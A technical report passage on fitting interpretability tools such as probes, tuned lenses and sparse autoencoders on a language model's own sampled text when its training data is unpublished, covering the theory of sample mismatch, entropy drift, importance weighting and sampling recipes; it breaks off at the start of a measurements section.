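# Using a model's own text to fit interpretability tools when its training data is undisclosed

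## What interpretability tools need text for, and why the training text is often missing

Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a neural network to learn how it computes its outputs. Much of their work concerns language models, which take in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every possible next token. Most tools for making sense of a model's internal numbers must first be fitted. A researcher runs a large amount of text through the model, records what the model computes, and adjusts the tool until it fits the record. The obvious text to use is the text the model was trained on, but many developers let anyone download a model without releasing its training text. One alternative is to have the model generate text and fit the tool on that.

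### Activations and calibration data

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets. They stay the same whatever text goes in, and a downloaded model consists of little else. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token it reads. In a transformer, the commonest design for language models, every layer adds something to the vector it receives. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write this as

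$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation entering layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what that layer adds. After the last layer the model turns the vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

The weights determine the functions $F_\ell$, but computing the activations $h_\ell$ also requires an input text. Court judgments and Python programs produce different sets of activations from the same weights, so anyone who fits a tool on activations chooses, deliberately or by default, which set the tool will describe.

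Engineers who compress models also have to choose text to run through the model, because they use the resulting activations to judge which weights they can round off or delete. Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024), in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, call this text "calibration data", the standard term in their field. The term applies equally well to the text researchers use to fit an interpretability tool.

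### Three tools and what they minimise

A probe is a small classifier that detects a labelled property from an activation. The usual form is logistic regression:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $y$ is the label (1 if the property is present), $w$ and $b$ are the numbers to fit, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-\log p(\text{correct label})$ over the labelled examples. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) averaged the activations over all the tokens of each text, then fitted logistic-regression probes for properties such as a review's sentiment and a news story's topic.

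A lens turns a middle layer's activation into a prediction of the next token. The oldest version, the logit lens, applies the model's own final step early: $\text{LogitLens}(h) = \text{LayerNorm}[h]\,W_U$, where LayerNorm rescales the vector and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts vectors into token scores. It has nothing to fit, so it needs no calibration data. It is also unreliable. On the models BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers its top guess was often just the token that had gone in. Representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer", as FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* documentation puts it, and the tuned lens corrects for this with a fitted matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

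$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The fit minimises the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope that it matches one concept. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the two halves as

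$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}f(h) + b_{dec}$$

The vector $f(h)$ records how strongly each feature is active, $\hat h$ is the reconstructed activation, and the function $\sigma$ sets weak entries to zero. There are many more features than there are numbers in $h$, but only a handful should be active at once. The loss $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(h)\rVert_0$ therefore penalizes both reconstruction error and the number of active features, $\lVert f(h)\rVert_0$, with $\lambda$ setting the penalty for each active feature.

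All three fits have the same shape:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\,\text{loss}(\theta; h)\,\right]$$

with $\theta$ for the tool's adjustable numbers and the average running over activations from the calibration data (paired with labels, in the case of a probe). Suppose a share $\alpha$ of that text is code and the rest is prose. The quantity to minimise is then $\alpha L_{code} + (1-\alpha)L_{prose}$. If a single setting of the tool is best for both, $\alpha$ makes no difference. If the tool has to trade one off against the other, $\alpha$ is the exchange rate.

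SAEs have a fixed dictionary size, so they nearly always have to trade some features off against others. A feature that lowers the loss by $g$ whenever it is active, and is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, lowers the average loss by roughly $pg$. A feature useful on one token in a thousand therefore lowers the average a thousand times as much as an equally helpful one needed on one token in a million, and a feature that is never useful on the calibration data doesn't lower it at all. The amount of calibration text matters as well as its mixture. Cho and colleagues fitted most of their SAEs on 100 million tokens, in which a one-in-a-million feature would appear about a hundred times. Training the tuned lens took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total.

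The labels used to train probes create another risk. If every positive example is formal prose and every negative one is slang, the probe can learn a direction for formality instead of the intended concept, and its average loss will still be very low.

### Fitting, interpreting and testing

Researchers also need text after fitting an SAE, because training yields only a list of unlabeled directions. To find out what a feature stands for, a researcher runs text through the model again, collects the passages on which that feature is most active, and reads them. This text can differ from the calibration data, and gaps in it cause separate errors. If it contains no chemistry, a feature for chemical reactions may look dead, or the researcher may mistake it for a cooking feature because recipes were the closest match.

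Testing a tool requires a third text. Belrose and colleagues fitted their lenses on one slice of a corpus and scored them on another, which shows that a lens has not merely memorised its examples, but not how it behaves on a different kind of text. To test that, they also took lenses fitted on RedPajama, an open imitation of the training set of Meta's LLaMA, and scored them on conversations between people and an assistant. Cho and colleagues likewise scored each SAE on several corpora, including children's stories. A claim that a tool "works" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the test text, and a good score is easiest to get on text from the same source as the calibration data.

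### Who has the training text

Researchers have tended to treat the training text as the proper calibration data and have used other text when they couldn't get it. McDougall and colleagues at Google fitted their SAEs for the company's Gemma 3 on text from the same distribution as its pretraining text. Belrose and colleagues, outside the large companies, used text held back from pretraining where it was public. For BLOOM and GPT-2, where it wasn't, they used the Pile, a public collection of English text. For OPT, a member of the team that built it helped them fit a lens on the private text.

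Developers rarely give outsiders that kind of help. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen developers on a hundred yes-or-no indicators of disclosure. Five of these concern the properties of the training data: its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether any third party has access to it, and whether outsiders could replicate it. The average score on these five was 15%, the lowest of any topic, and eight companies scored zero. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all publish their models' weights, but each earned only one of the five points, for stating how much data it had used.

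Fear of lawsuits is the best-attested reason developers withhold training text. Publishing a corpus gives potential claimants evidence against the developer. Wan and colleagues say copyright litigation discourages openness about data, and note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. EleutherAI, the research group that assembled the Pile, says lawsuits have "drastically decreased the transparency companies engage in". In *The Common Pile v0.1*, its announcement of a successor dataset, the group adds that researchers at some companies have cited lawsuits as the reason they cannot release data-centred work. EleutherAI campaigns for open data and is reporting these researchers' accounts second-hand, but its own experience is consistent with them. The Pile included Books3, a collection of roughly 191,000 copyrighted titles from a pirate website, and a Danish anti-piracy group forced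 Books3 offline in July 2023, according to Quartz's *The pipeline that fed creative work into AI systems*.

Privacy is another reason companies withhold training data. Williams and colleagues note that training sets may contain proprietary and personal data. Competition is probably a reason too, but the evidence is weaker. Wan and colleagues suggest it as an explanation for secrecy about computing power, and extending it to data is an inference. Companies can still disclose information about their data despite these pressures. IBM earned all five points for data properties, and Wan and colleagues conclude that organisational choice explains much of the difference between companies.

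New laws will not fill the gap. Orr (2026) explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that California and the European Union require developers to publish summaries of their training data. California's law covers twelve categories of information, including sources, intellectual property status and personal information, according to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026). A summary might help a researcher pick a better substitute, but it does not provide the training text that the researcher would run through a model to collect activations.

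### Closed-data and open-data models

Anyone can run and inspect the weights of a closed-data model, but its developer has not published the training data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, call such models open-weights but not open-data, citing DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 as examples. The pattern persists among newer releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. Mozilla compares open models, including Moonshot's K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed rivals.

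Some models do have published training data, and most of these come from non-profit and academic groups. The research institute Ai2 released the weights, code and training data of its 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models together, and its *Olmo 3* announcement lists Stanford's Marin and Swiss AI's Apertus as other fully open models. The most recent are five small models from 30 November 2026, which Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents as bringing the approach of Pythia, a much-studied suite from 2023, to a newer generation.

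| Model | Training data | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | The Pile | Widely used in research, but dated: the largest model scores around chance on a standard knowledge test, and inputs stop at 2,048 tokens | Ai2 |
| Comma v0.1 (2025) | Common Pile, openly licensed and public domain text | Two 7-billion-parameter models | EleutherAI |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Published in full | Olmo 3.1 followed in December 2025 | Ai2 |
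| Olmicro (2026) | Published in full | Five base models, 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters | Ai2 |
| Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek-R1 | Size stated, contents undisclosed | Flagship open-weight models of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek in May 2025 | Wan and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B, Phi-2, the first Gemma | Unpublished | Older models, still common in the experiments on calibration data | Williams and colleagues |

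Pythia is an open-data model, but the distributors of its training dataset, the Pile, have withdrawn it over copyright. Copies survive, but *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) records that some organisations that wanted to use the Pile could not do so for legal or ethical reasons. Open-data models are still indispensable for judging any substitute for training text, because they are the only models for which a researcher can fit one tool on the training text, fit a second on the substitute, and compare the two.

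### P, Q and D

This report uses three letters for distributions of text. P is the distribution the model trained on, Q is the distribution the model produces when sampled, and D is the distribution on which the finished tool will be used, such as customer conversations or a coding agent's working logs.

P covers several kinds of text, because developers train models in stages. The largest Olmicro model was trained on about 5.07 trillion tokens in general pretraining, then 100 billion curated tokens, then another 100 billion for handling long inputs. A base model, which is trained only to predict text, may have no further training after these stages. A post-trained model has been trained further as an assistant or reasoner, on very different data.

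Without P, researchers most commonly use a public web corpus such as C4 or FineWeb. Nearly all developers train on web text, so the corpus probably overlaps with P, but researchers have to guess the proportions. A web corpus is a poor match for some models, such as Phi-2, whose training data included a substantial share of synthetic text from GPT-3.5. For assistants, researchers often use chat logs. Although McDougall and colleagues had access to the Gemma models' pretraining text, they built their chat data by taking users' prompts from two public collections and having the models write new replies.

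Self-sampling takes all the calibration data from the model under study. In its purest form, the researcher supplies only the BOS token, which marks the start of a text, and the model continues from there. Williams and colleagues did this for compression, and Cho and colleagues did it for SAEs. Both teams reasoned that training teaches a model to imitate P, so its samples should resemble P.

That reasoning applies directly to only one of the three questions self-sampling raises, which is whether Q resembles P. A researcher can answer that question by comparing texts, without fitting any tool.

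A tool fitted on Q is accurate if it correctly describes the model's computation. Belrose and colleagues tested their lens for this by removing the directions it relied on most and checking that the model's own output changed too. A tool can pass such a test even if Q is a poor match for P, provided the relevant mechanisms in the model work the same way on both. It can also fail when Q matches P perfectly, if the tool is too simple to capture what the model does.

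The tool also has to work on D, and even fitting it on the real training text might not be enough for that. A company that wants a probe for malicious instructions hidden in web pages cares about passages that are rare in P and perhaps rarer still in Q. It needs to know how much higher the probe's average loss on D is than that of a probe fitted on D itself.

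## When a model's samples match its training data, in theory

The argument that a model's samples should resemble P comes from the loss that pretraining minimises. Training adjusts a base model's weights to raise the probability of each token that actually comes next in text from P. Write $P(x)$ for the probability of a document $x$ in the training distribution and $Q(x)$ for its probability under the model, which is the product of the model's next-token probabilities along the document. The average loss is the cross-entropy

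$$H(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[-\log Q(x)\right]$$

Adding and subtracting $\log P(x)$ inside the average splits it into two parts:

$$H(P,Q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[-\log P(x)\right]}_{H(P)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}$$

The entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and changing the weights doesn't affect it. Training can reduce only the KL divergence, which reaches zero when Q equals P. A base model with the lowest possible loss would therefore generate every document as often as it occurs in the training distribution, so its samples would be equivalent to fresh text from P.

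In *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) give conditions that guarantee a fitted model converges on P as the training set grows. The training documents must be independent draws from P, some setting of the weights must reproduce P exactly, and the best setting must be unique. Some strong technical conditions must also hold. They doubt that any setting of the weights reproduces P in practice. If none does, training moves toward the available model with the smallest KL divergence from P.

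The training loss is not enough to determine that divergence. The loss is the sum of the divergence and $H(P)$, the entropy of web text, which is unknown. A loss of 2 nats per token could include a divergence of 0.05 nats or 0.5 nats.

### Small errors over long documents

The divergence between whole documents is the sum of the divergences at each token. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, build their analysis on this chain rule, which is exact:

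$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim P}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Suppose a model is off by an average of 0.05 nats per token, a modest figure chosen for illustration. Over 512 tokens, the divergence adds up to 25.6 nats.

To see what 25.6 nats allows, it helps to switch to total variation distance, $d_{TV}$, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Pinsker's inequality links the two measures:

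$$d_{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}$$

At 25.6 nats the right-hand side is about 3.6. The distance can never exceed 1, so the inequality gives no information about it. In this example, the inequality stops being informative at 2 nats, after only 40 tokens.

An uninformative bound doesn't show that the samples are bad, but *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a very accurate model that produces very bad samples. This hypothetical model follows the true distribution perfectly, except that at each token it has a 1-in-$T$ chance of switching to random words for the rest of the document, where $T$ is the document's length. With $T = 512$, this flaw adds at most about 0.002 nats per token to the model's loss, or 1 nat per document. Yet about 63% of the documents have switched to random words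 by their last token, and about 37% of all the tokens a researcher would fit a tool on are random.

Theorists have studied whether next-token training must produce errors that grow with document length. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures error over whole documents by squared Hellinger distance, which has a fixed maximum, as total variation does. Its guarantee doesn't worsen with length if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution. Otherwise, training can settle on a model whose error exceeds that of the best available model by a factor proportional to length. Xu and colleagues reply that this factor comes from the choice of measure. Under KL divergence, training lands close to the best available model at any length, although the error due to limited training data still grows with length.

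Both results are correct, but the one about Hellinger distance is more relevant to self-sampling, because a tool's average loss depends on how often each sort of context appears in the calibration data. A small Hellinger distance guarantees that those frequencies are about right. A model that is merely the closest available, at 25 nats, comes with no such guarantee. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) is more hopeful, attributing the errors seen in practice to architecture, data and optimisation rather than to a basic limit of next-token prediction. If so, better models could have less of this problem.

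### Entropy drift

One measurable symptom of these errors is a gap between the entropy of the model's samples, $H(Q)$, and its loss on real text, $H(P,Q)$. The two would be equal if Q equalled P. Braverman and colleagues tested this on four models and found the samples less predictable than real text every time. They express the result as the number of plausible choices for the next word. For GPT-2 the number was 23.7 on real text and 61.2 in long generations, a gap of about 0.95 nats per word.

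The gap grows gradually as a sample gets longer. In training, the model predicts each token from real text, but in sampling it predicts from its own output. One odd token makes the next context slightly unlike anything in P. The model's predictions are less certain in such contexts, so more odd tokens follow.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the measurement on 19 base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model was given 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a solution to a coding problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' loss on the human-written continuations stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of their own continuations rose.

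Increasing model size barely narrowed the gap on the two prose datasets, where the gap scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05. On code, the exponent was about −0.3. Cao and colleagues calculate that with an exponent of −0.1, cutting the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. With an exponent of −0.3, it would take about two thousand times as much.

Their explanation is that language has a long tail of rare items. In a simplified setting where a model derails whenever it emits a token that appeared only once in its training data, the chance of derailing at each step falls as $m^{1/a-1}$. Here $m$ is the number of training tokens and $a$ describes how quickly word frequencies fall off from common to rare. For prose, $a$ is about 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely lowers the chance of derailing, because it keeps bringing in new rare items. For the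 code dataset, $a$ is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3. These predictions match the measurements well, but the comparison covers only three datasets. All four model families predate 2025, and the two newer ones improved faster with size than the two older ones, so current models may well drift less.

A researcher can look for this drift in a closed-data model without any data from P by plotting the entropy of the model's predictions against position in the sample. A steep rise suggests drift, but a flat line is only weak evidence against it, since a model could have the right entropy and the wrong mixture of subjects. If drift grows with length, many short samples should resemble P more closely than a few long ones, but they would leave out the activations that a model computes deep into a long document.

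### Which errors the loss penalises

$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is an average over P, so it measures how much the model underestimates the probability of real text. It becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to anything that occurs in P. Language models never give any token a probability of exactly zero, so nothing in P is impossible to sample. Giving probability to text that never occurs in P raises the divergence only by leaving less probability for real text, which is why the derailing model is penalized so little. Cotterell and colleagues note that models trained to minimize this divergence therefore spread some probability over gibberish, which does little harm when scoring text but can cause problems when generating it.

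The penalty for making something rare even rarer is also tiny. Take a kind of context that makes up one token in a million in P, and a model that produces it only a tenth as often. Treating this as the model's only error, and counting just whether a token is of that kind, the divergence is

$$10^{-6}\ln 10 + (1-10^{-6})\ln\frac{1-10^{-6}}{1-10^{-7}} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-6} \text{ nats}$$

Training has almost nothing to gain by correcting that, and no one would notice it in the loss.

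*The Coverage Principle* (2025) is more encouraging about Q. It studies coverage, the probability that a pretrained model places on high-quality responses, and shows that next-token training improves coverage faster than cross-entropy, without the same dependence on length. So a model may still be able to produce good text even where its total divergence is large. A user who generates many answers and keeps the best needs this kind of coverage, but calibration data come from ordinary samples, so good text also has to appear reasonably often.

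### Temperature and post-training

The argument from cross-entropy applies to samples drawn from a base model at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. People often lower the temperature or drop unlikely tokens because the text reads better. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to between 0.95 and 0.8 reduced the entropy of the samples but raised the loss on human text. Since $H(P)$ is fixed, any rise in the loss on P is a rise in $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$. A lower temperature can therefore cancel the upward drift in entropy and still leave the samples less varied and, by this measure, further from P.

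Post-training removes the basis of the argument. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score well, regardless of how often they occur in any corpus. Fine-tuning on example conversations still minimises cross-entropy, but on different data and usually only for the responses. At best, this is a reason to expect realistic replies to realistic prompts, but not to expect samples from the BOS token alone to match the pretraining text.

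The instruction-tuned models that Cao and colleagues tested had lower entropy and higher loss on human text than their base versions. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effect grew with model size, until the largest models had too little entropy rather than too much. Not all the other families followed that pattern.

Training in stages causes a milder form of the same problem, because the loss measures the model's fit to the text in use at the time. If a base model finishes pretraining on a small curated mixture, as the Olmicro models do, its samples are probably skewed towards that mixture and only partly reflect the trillions of tokens before it.

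### When a mismatch changes the tool

A mismatch between Q and P matters only if it changes the fitted tool, which depends on how well the tool can fit at all. For example, suppose $x$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, which stand for three kinds of context, with 2 the rare one. The true relation is $y = x^2$, and the tool is a straight line fitted by least squares.

| $x$ | Share in P | Share in Q | True $y$ | Line fitted on P | Line fitted on Q |
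|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1 | 1.53 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 4 | 3.20 | 2.26 |

No line passes through all three points, so least squares leaves some error, most of it where there is least data. Under P, the best line has slope 1.67 and predicts 3.2 at $x = 2$. Under Q, which is only 0.1 from P in total variation distance, the best line has slope 1.14 and predicts about 2.26, less than three-fifths of the true value.

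The line fitted on Q also looks better than the line fitted on P when each is tested on the data it was fitted on, with an average squared error of 0.035 compared with 0.16. But when tested on P, the line fitted on Q has an error of 0.31, nearly twice that of the line fitted on P. A researcher without access to the model's training data can compute only the 0.035.

Now let the tool be a curve, $y = a + bx + cx^2$. The fitted curve passes through all three points under P, Q or any other weighting that includes all three values, so the shares don't affect the fit. But if Q never produced $x = 2$, infinitely many curves would fit the other two points perfectly, and the data wouldn't determine which was right.

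*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows how the slope of a straight-line fit depends on where the $x$ values fall when the true relation is curved, even with no noise in the data. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) proves that this happens if and only if the relation is nonlinear.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, cover a wider class of models and finite amounts of noisy data. They prove that if the family of models contains the truth, an ordinary unweighted fit on the wrong distribution is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. The remaining error on the target text is roughly

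$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(I_D\, I_Q^{-1}\right)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, and $I_D$ and $I_Q$ record how precisely the target text and the calibration data pin down each of the tool's parameters. If a parameter matters on D but the samples hardly exercise it, the ratio is large and the fit needs more samples. It will still reach the right answer in the end, which is not true of the straight line.

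Most interpretability tools are like the straight line. A tuned lens is usually too simple to reproduce the layers it skips, and an SAE's dictionary can hold only a limited number of features. A linear probe could be exact if the model represents the property along a single direction, but otherwise it also has to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others.

Ge and colleagues also assume that the relation between input and answer is the same on both distributions. This is always true for an SAE, because the answer is the activation itself. It may not be true for a lens, which receives only one token's activation. The model's final prediction depends on the whole preceding text, and later layers may add information from other tokens, so the same activation could have different average final predictions in two kinds of text. For a probe, the assumption fails if formality, or some other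 stand-in for the labelled property, is associated with different labels in the samples and in D.

### Rare features

SAEs are harmed most when samples leave out rare text. A feature that fires on one in a million tokens of P fires about 100 times in 100 million tokens. If the model undersamples the relevant text tenfold, the count drops to about 10. Those 10 firings might come from only two or three documents, because firings tend to cluster: a document that mentions an obscure enzyme once usually mentions it again. If the model undersamples the text a hundredfold, the feature fires once on average, and if firings were independent, it would be missing from more than a third of datasets of that size.

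Sampling more text from the model helps when a feature has too few examples. A billion tokens would bring the count back to 100, which is enough for the fit to learn the right direction. But the feature's share of the average loss would stay ten times too small at any sample size, so in a dictionary of fixed size, the feature would still tend to lose its place to a more common one. Only a larger dictionary or a different weighting helps with that competition.

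### Importance weighting

Statistics has a standard correction for samples that come from the wrong distribution, called importance weighting. Each sample counts in proportion to how much too rare it is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\text{loss}(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\text{loss}(x)\right]$$

In the straight-line example, the weights are 0.86, 1.03 and 10. Multiplying the shares in Q by these weights gives the shares in P, and the fitted line again predicts 3.2 at $x = 2$. Ge and colleagues show that weighting can be the best available method when the tool cannot match the truth, provided the weights have an upper limit.

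For a closed-data model, we can compute $Q(x)$ for any document, but the numerator, $P(x)$, is unknown. Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, addressed this problem for image generators. They trained a classifier to tell real images from generated ones and converted its output into an estimate of the ratio. Weighting the samples this way reduced the bias in standard quality scores by 23% for one generator and 13% for another. However, the classifier needs real examples, which are unavailable for a closed-data model. A researcher could substitute a public web corpus, but the weights would then shift the weighted samples towards that corpus, and it would be simpler to fit the tool on the corpus directly.

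Even if P were known, weighting whole documents would be impractical at the divergence calculated above. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions the method needs about $e^{\mathrm{KL}(P \| Q)}$ samples, and that far fewer are not enough. At 25.6 nats, that is 130 billion documents of 512 tokens each, or 67 trillion tokens, about thirteen times the general pretraining text of the largest Olmicro model.

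Coarser weights require far fewer samples. In the straight-line example, the divergence between the two distributions is 0.15 nats, and $e^{0.15}$ is about 1.2, so the correction requires few extra samples. Similarly, a researcher who knew only that P was, say, 15% code could reweight the samples to match. This would fix the balance between code and prose but not any imbalance within either. Some developers disclose such proportions without releasing the text, and those proportions would be useful for self-sampling.

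### A risk bound for generated data

The closest thing to a general guarantee for tools fitted on generated data comes from image classification. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, a study from November, trained classifiers on mixtures of real images and images from a generator that had learned from the same real images. They bound the excess risk, which is how far the classifier's expected error on real images can lie above the lowest error possible for a classifier of its type. With $n$ real images and $r$ generated images for each real one, the main terms are

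$$\text{excess risk} \lesssim \frac{2r}{1+r}\,M\,d_{TV}(P,Q) + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(1+r)\,n}} + \dots$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Adding generated images increases the first term, the penalty for learning from the wrong distribution, and shrinks the second, which reflects the size of the training set. The terms left out cover the classifier's error on its own training set, how much the classifier changes when one training image changes, and how much the generator does.

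The penalty is based on the fact that a given classifier's average loss can differ by at most $M\,d_{TV}(P,Q)$ between P and Q. This bound also applies to the straight line fitted on Q. Its largest squared error is 3.0 and the distance is 0.1, so its average squared error could rise by at most 0.30 from Q to P. It actually rises by 0.27.

Kua and Song tested four kinds of generator and four kinds of classifier on six image datasets. On five datasets, generators tended to help less when the classifiers could be used to show that the generated images were further from the real ones. Ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and rotating the real images, achieved most of the largest gains without any generator. Kua and Song use the bound to explain such trends, not as a numerical guarantee, because bounds of this type are often too loose to be informative about deep networks.

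The general trade-off should carry over to interpretability tools. Generated text gives a researcher more data but introduces some distortion, which adding more generated text cannot remove. Self-sampling is the extreme case because it uses no real text, so $r$ is effectively infinite and the penalty reaches its maximum of $2M\,d_{TV}(P,Q)$.

The bound's numbers do not carry over to interpretability tools. The bound assumes a loss with a fixed maximum, which the squared error of an SAE and the KL loss of a lens lack unless capped. For documents of any substantial length, the total variation distance may also be close to 1, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. Total variation also ignores similarity. It treats two documents that differ by a comma as completely different, although the model may compute nearly the same activations for both, so a tool could work well on P even when the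 bound does not guarantee it.

Kua and Song's method of estimating the distance is easier to reuse. They took the largest gap between any classifier's error rates on real and generated images, which cannot exceed the total variation distance. A researcher could do the same with a lens by measuring how often its top prediction for a token matches the model's. If they match on 80% of tokens in fresh samples and 65% in text from D, then Q and D are at least 0.15 apart in total variation distance. The same comparison with P would require some of the training text.

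## What models write when given no prompt

Researchers can't determine from theory how far a model's samples differ from its training text, so they have to measure the samples. The results depend partly on the starting input, because anything more than a neutral starting token adds information from outside the model.

### Sampling recipes

The simplest method gives the model only the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the researcher draws one at random according to those probabilities and appends it. This repeats until the model produces an end-of-text token or the sample reaches a length limit. Williams and colleagues wanted examples of 2,048 tokens, so they appended another sample whenever one ended early. Cho and colleagues collected between 58 million and 180 million tokens from each model.

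Generating text from only the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token keeps out outside text, but the sampling settings still affect what the model writes. In *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) used BOS-only samples to help models keep old skills during further training. They sampled at temperature 1 with a "top-p" of 0.95. At each step, this discarded the least likely tokens, up to about 5% of the probability, so many rare tokens could not appear.

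Some researchers also control the first token after BOS. Gemma, Mistral and Llama models were trained on several languages, and their unprompted samples reflect that mix. Williams and colleagues were comparing the samples with English corpora, so for these models they restricted the first token to common English words, such as "the", and did not constrain the rest of the text. This restriction steers the model toward English, but it also excludes documents that open with a name, a number or a line of code.

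*LLM-QAT* (2023), a quantization method, instead picks the first token at random from the whole vocabulary. It then uses the model's most likely token for each of the next three to five positions and samples normally after that. Using the most likely token throughout produced text that repeated the same few tokens. Starting from a random token adds variety, but if every token is equally likely, a sample is as likely to begin with an obscure word fragment as with "The". *Recover-LoRA* (2025) used the same method, but in one case it generated the text for a distilled DeepSeek model with Llama 3.2 1B, which is not self-sampling.

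A temperature schedule varies the openings without supplying any text. Williams and colleagues let the temperature $t_i$ change over the first $n$ tokens and then hold steady:

$$P(w \mid w_{<i}) = \frac{\exp(u_w/t_i)}{\sum_{v}\exp(u_v/t_i)}, \qquad t_i = \begin{cases} t_{\text{initial}} + \frac{i}{n}\,(t_{\text{final}} - t_{\text{initial}}) & \text{if } i \le n \\ t_{\text{final}} & \text{if } i > n \end{cases}$$

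Here $u_w$ is the model's score for token $w$. Suppose the temperature falls from 2 to 1 over ten tokens, and one token is 100 times as likely as another at temperature 1. Under this schedule, it is only about 11 times as likely at the first step, 22 times at the fifth, and 100 times from the tenth onwards. Williams and colleagues tried 25 combinations of starting and final temperatures but kept both at 1 for their main comparisons. A researcher who picks the schedule with the best benchmark scores lets information about the benchmark influence the generated text.

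Post-trained models allow another method, because they are trained on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which puts special markers around each turn. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 Instruct models only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the models wrote plausible user requests. The researchers then added the markers that close that turn and open the assistant's, and the models answered their own requests. This produced four million requests with replies. More than half of the requests they categorised asked for information. The next most common categories were creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics.

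The template contains no subject matter, but it steers the model towards its post-training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on OLMo 2 13B, whose post-training data is public. It matched each of 1,000 samples to the most similar post-training example. The average similarity, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.857 after the BOS token alone and 0.892 after the opening of the template. Without a score for unrelated text, it is hard to say how close these matches are.

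*Magpie* also works on models whose developers computed the fine-tuning loss only on replies. The cross-entropy argument gives no reason to expect realistic requests from these models, but Xu and colleagues suspect that the models implicitly memorise the distribution of requests.

Finally, a researcher can take real users' prompts and have the model write only the replies, as Google's team did for its Gemma chat data. The subjects, languages and difficulty then come largely from the users. This helps if the prompts resemble those in D, but otherwise the tool is fitted to conversations unlike those in D. Bansal and Sanghavi instead used prompts from their fine-tuning datasets, which limited the replies to mathematics in one experiment and medicine in the other.

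### Measurements of base-model samples

Cho and colleagues counted how much of each model's vocabulary appeared in its BOS-only samples:

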